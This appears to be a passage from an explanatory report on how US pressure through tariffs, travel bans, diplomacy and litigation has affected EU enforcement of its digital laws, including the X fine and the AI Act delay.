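The Trump administration objects to these laws on two main grounds, the first of which is economic. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* quotes President Trump describing digital regulation and taxes as "designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology". American companies bear most of the burden of the DMA, but its thresholds are based on size and also cover ByteDance.

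The other objection is that enforcement amounts to censorship. The Journal's *EU hits social media firm X with €120m fine* reports that, before the Commission announced the fine, Vice President JD Vance warned the EU against "attacking" American companies through "censorship". In an earlier statement quoted by The Record, X called possible enforcement "an unprecedented act of political censorship". The objection does not fit the December 2025 decision well, because none of the three breaches was a failure to remove a post, and two concerned requirements to give the public more information. It has more force against other parts of the DSA, since a platform that fears a fine may remove lawful posts to be safe.

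Washington has used several kinds of pressure:

- **Tariffs.** In August 2025 Trump threatened additional tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. That November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.
- **Travel bans.** In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had led the drafting of the DSA.
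- **Diplomacy.** In September 2026, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators.
- **Litigation.** The application in the X case came three weeks later.

The EU has mostly replied that it alone decides its laws. In *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Cook and Chan (2026) report that Regnier called legislating to protect citizens the EU's "sovereign right" and said the Commission had a solid case against X. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, was milder at the G20 meeting, where she argued that the United States was reaching similar protections through state laws and the courts. Stan cites Meta's August 2026 settlement with 51 attorneys general, in which the company agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook.

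### What the pressure changed

The EU's clearest documented concession is in the EU-US trade framework of August 2025, which set a 15 per cent tariff on most European exports. The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecoms companies for their traffic, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The text did not commit the EU to change the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act. A month earlier, the Centre for European Reform's *The EU must keep digital policy off the table* (2025) had argued against bargaining over such rules at all. It pointed out that Britain had refused to give up its digital services tax despite strong pressure from Trump's advisers.

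There is also some evidence that US pressure affected the timing of enforcement. In early September 2025 the Commission delayed fining Google under ordinary competition law, reportedly because the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, was worried about the tariff talks. It announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The pressure has changed working habits as well. By February 2026 the head of the Commission's DSA enforcement team, Prabhat Agarwal, was describing the work as "more adversarial" than before, and his staff had begun using disappearing messages.

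Critics infer a good deal more. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) describes enforcement as increasingly vulnerable to "coordinated political resistance". American pressure may lie behind the small fines, the long investigations and the delay to the AI Act, but the delay is the weakest of these examples. European companies had asked for it, the standards were late, and the omnibus left alone the DSA and the DMA, the laws Washington complained about most. The amendment also did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, most of whose leading providers are American.

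The Commission also fined X less than two weeks after Lutnick's offer on steel, and in August 2026 it put ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules as a very large search engine. The threats did not stop enforcement, but they may have made fines smaller or discouraged officials from opening some cases. That would be very hard to prove from the Commission's published decisions.
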